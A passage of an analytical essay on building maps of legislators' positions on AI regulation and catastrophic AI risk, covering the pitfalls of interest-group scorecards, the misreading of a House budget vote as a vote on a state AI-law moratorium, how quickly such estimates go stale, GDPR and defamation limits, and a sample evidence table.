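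The campaign could have avoided the mistake without knowing Boyd's real views. Suppose it thought Boyd was almost certainly an immovable opponent, with a small chance of being persuadable as described. If a wasted briefing does no harm, the $10,000 is worth spending whenever that chance is above about 6 percent. A party label is rarely strong enough evidence to be about 94 percent sure that a silent member can't be persuaded.

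Bryson mentions a disagreement about how many supporters to aim for. Research on passing policies tends to favour the smallest coalition that can win, because each extra supporter may want a concession, while research on collaborative planning favours a larger one that can sustain the policy after it passes. Uncertainty about members' positions is another reason to aim for more than 13 supporters.

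The mistake about Ames would matter more earlier, when a campaign is looking for someone to introduce the bill. The campaign then needs a member who will work on the bill for months, and it could lose most of a session waiting for Ames.

### What scorecards get wrong

Many stakeholder maps borrow positions from interest groups' scorecards, which use only a small selection of votes. The conservative economic group Club for Growth examined 1,021 floor votes and used 36 of them (19 from the House and 17 from the Senate), according to its *2025 Scorecard Methodology*. It gave more points to the votes it considered important.

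Interest groups often rate legislators on votes that divide them cleanly into friends and enemies. James Snyder showed in *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992) that this can make legislators look more extreme than they are. Imagine a scale of support for AI regulation from 0 to 100, where legislators vote for any bill less strict than their own position. A group rates them on ten bills, with strictness 46, 47 and so on up to 55. A legislator at 60 votes for all ten and scores 100 percent, while a legislator at 40 votes for none and scores 0. If the ten bills were spread evenly from 5 to 95, the two legislators would score 60 and 40 percent.

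These are two of the members a campaign might most want to win over or use as credible go-betweens, but the scorecard makes one look like an extreme supporter and the other like an opponent who can't be persuaded. The distortion matters less for some purposes, such as comparing a committee's average with the whole chamber's. *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings* (Herron 2000) developed a correction that brought ratings closer to members' true preferences in simulations.

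The selection also changes from year to year. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999) point out in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers* that this can shift and stretch the scale. A senator's score can fall from 80 to 60 because the group picked harder votes, even if the senator's positions haven't changed. In a dissertation, Kisaalita (2020) found that a small set of votes doesn't necessarily distort estimates of members' positions, but certain kinds of votes can alter them substantially.

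Two scorecards can also agree merely because both reflect the left–right split in Congress. *The R2 = .93* (Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues, 1999) compared ratings by liberal and conservative groups, which are close to mirror images of each other. Most votes in Congress divide members along the same left–right line, so almost any selection of votes will reproduce it. An "AI scorecard" built from party-line votes could also reproduce that line without showing where members stand on AI.

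Some scorecards are wrong about what members voted on. The *2025 Legislative Scorecard* (2026) from the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, scores House members on twelve items, two of which concern the 2025 budget package. One is the package itself, and the other is a "Cruz Amendment" that would ban state and local AI laws. According to the AFL-CIO website, the House passed the amendment by 218 to 214.

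The Cruz amendment was a Senate proposal, which the AFL-CIO (2025) itself called a "so-called 'compromise'" in a letter to senators on June 30, 2025. The Clerk of the House records a 218 to 214 vote on the budget package, and Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 189* (2025) describes it as the House accepting the Senate's version on July 3. The Senate had removed the ban two days earlier, as the Union Label and Service Trades Department, another part of the AFL-CIO, correctly noted. The website's entry has no date or roll-call number, but the matching bill and tally leave little doubt that it shows the vote on final passage.

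The budget reconciliation bill no longer contained the ban on state AI laws when the House passed it. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Passes $3.4T Budget Reconciliation Bill, POTUS to Sign Tomorrow*, every Republican except Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick voted yes. Reading the vote as a position on the ban makes Massie and Fitzpatrick look like defenders of state AI laws. It also makes Marjorie Taylor Greene look like a supporter of the ban, although she had promised to vote against the package if the ban was still in it. A campaigner who copied the results into a map of positions on state AI laws would make the same mistake for all 432 votes.

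### How publication changes the picture

Once estimates of people's positions are public, those people can change what they say and how they vote in response. Club for Growth tries to send members of Congress a "key vote" alert before the votes it cares about, so they know which votes are likely to count towards their score. That may win the group some votes, but it makes those votes worse evidence of what members would do when they aren't being scored. Statements are even easier to adjust. If a tracker gives an A to anyone who mentions catastrophic risk, a member can get one with a single press release. Comparing what members say before and after a tracker publishes its criteria would help to show how much they adjust their statements.

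A label can also harden a position. A member who has never thought about AI may read that they oppose safety rules, and hear from grateful donors and angry activists that same week. Supporting the rules later would look like giving in. In the committee example, the label could become true even if Boyd never sees it. Because of the label, the campaign doesn't call Boyd, but an industry lobbyist does, and Boyd votes no. Anyone who then checked the map against the vote would conclude that the map had been right.

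Publishing these estimates can also help opponents. A super PAC could use a list of worried members in close races to choose whom to campaign against, and both sides could send lobbyists to the members listed as undecided. Campaigns therefore have good reason to publish members' records but keep their own target lists private.

Voters may misread interest groups' scores. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, asked 3,178 Americans how liberal or conservative large interest groups were. About 40 percent of the answers were "don't know". When people did give an answer, they tended to assume that the group shared their own views. In later experiments, respondents saw real ratings of their own representatives, and a good rating made them more likely to support the representative even when they disagreed with the group that gave it. So a high score from an industry group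 with a pleasant name could help a member with voters who want strict AI rules. Broockman and colleagues caution that these effects might not hold in a competitive campaign, where opponents would explain who the group is.

### How quickly estimates go out of date

In the summer of 2026, a map of policymakers' positions based on the fight over the state-law moratorium would have put Ted Cruz among the opponents of AI regulation. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz was working on a safety bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. Cruz had posted that the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

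Forecasts for the bill went out of date even faster. Gold's sources thought the senators might introduce it the following week. By September 15, according to Roll Call, they still hadn't released it, and Thune wasn't sure it would gain any support. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. A campaigner who had planned the month around the first report would have been badly prepared by September 15.

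The old map's estimate that Cruz supported limiting state laws was still the best available, because his post, as Gold quotes it, was about biological and nuclear threats and did not mention those laws. An analyst should separately date the estimate of a person's position on each issue.

Public statements made the same week also filled some gaps in the record. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could "self-police". Senator Thom Tillis rejected President Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but wanted the industry to take the lead on regulation.

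It makes sense to review a map of positions every few months, and also straight after a major incident, an election or a statement by a party leader, because a fixed expiry date would not account for sudden shifts. If 3 percent of positions change in an ordinary month, about 83 percent of the map is still right after six months. If one dramatic week then changes another 15 percent of positions, the figure drops to 71 percent.

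### Privacy and the law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives data on political opinions the same special protection as data on health and religion. Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, and one exception covers data the person has "manifestly made public". A speech in parliament or a signature on an open letter should qualify, but a language model's guess about a member who has said nothing on the issue does not, because the member never made it public. Support for an AI law is clearly a political opinion, while a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is less clearly one, but a lobbying campaign that records such beliefs for political purposes would be unwise to rely on the difference.

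The EU's Court of Justice has read these protections broadly. It ruled in 2022 that they can cover ordinary information from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. In 2024 it ruled that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising. By analogy, one public remark about AI probably doesn't permit a campaign to collect everything else that hints at the speaker's politics.

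Even when the exception applies, a publisher needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data and usually has to tell people that it holds data about them. In 2021 the French data protection authority fined Monsanto €400,000 over a stakeholder map, mainly because the company had not informed the people listed in it. Consultants had listed more than 200 politicians, journalists, scientists and campaigners involved in the debate over the weedkiller glyphosate, and had scored each from 1 to 5 on influence, credibility and support for Monsanto. The authority accepted that lobbyists may keep such files without asking for consent.

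EU countries make exemptions from the GDPR for journalism and academic research, and the details vary. The GDPR covers a Brussels campaign's map of the European Parliament but not most American trackers of Congress, and Britain has kept very similar rules. American law gives wide protection to speech about public officials. An official who sues for defamation has to show that the publisher knew a factual claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Showing a map's evidence and labeling its guesses therefore reduces the publisher's legal risk.

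Publishing a guess about someone's views can be unfair even when it is legal. Voters have a strong claim to know what their representatives have said and done, but a much weaker claim to a statistical prediction that a named Republican secretly fears AI. That prediction could lose the member the president's support because of what similar colleagues think. The case for publishing predictions about congressional aides or company scientists is weaker still, because they don't answer to voters. A reasonable rule is to publish the records of named people and to report predictions only for groups. Answers that people gave in confidence should be left out entirely.

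### What a sound map reports

A sound map starts with one precise question and gives the evidence for each answer. The table shows a possible map for the question "Could advanced AI cause mass death or loss of human control?" The last member listed is invented.

| Person | Answer | Evidence | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don Beyer | Yes | Called even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity too serious to ignore | Quoted in January 2026 | Strong |
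| Ted Cruz | Yes, through biological or nuclear threats | Said he was working on a bill to address such risks | September 2026 | Medium |
| Mike Johnson | Leans no | Said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated | September 15, 2026 | Medium |
| Jill Tokuda | Leans yes | Asked a witness about loss of control and restated the witness's view | Quoted in January 2026 | Weak |
| Member from a farming district | Unknown | None found | Last searched December 1, 2026 | None |

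The grade describes the strength of the evidence, so a weak grade doesn't mean Tokuda is only slightly worried. Johnson gets a medium grade because someone can think a fear is overstated without thinking the outcome is impossible. If an office disputes an entry, the publisher can add the dated reply and leave the original evidence in place.

"Unknown" is a separate answer, not a neutral score, and the date of the last search shows readers whether anyone has looked recently.

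Totals need a range, such as 9 to 19 for a committee with 9 members marked yes and 10 unknown. The publisher can add a narrower forecast if it also states what it assumes about the unknown members.
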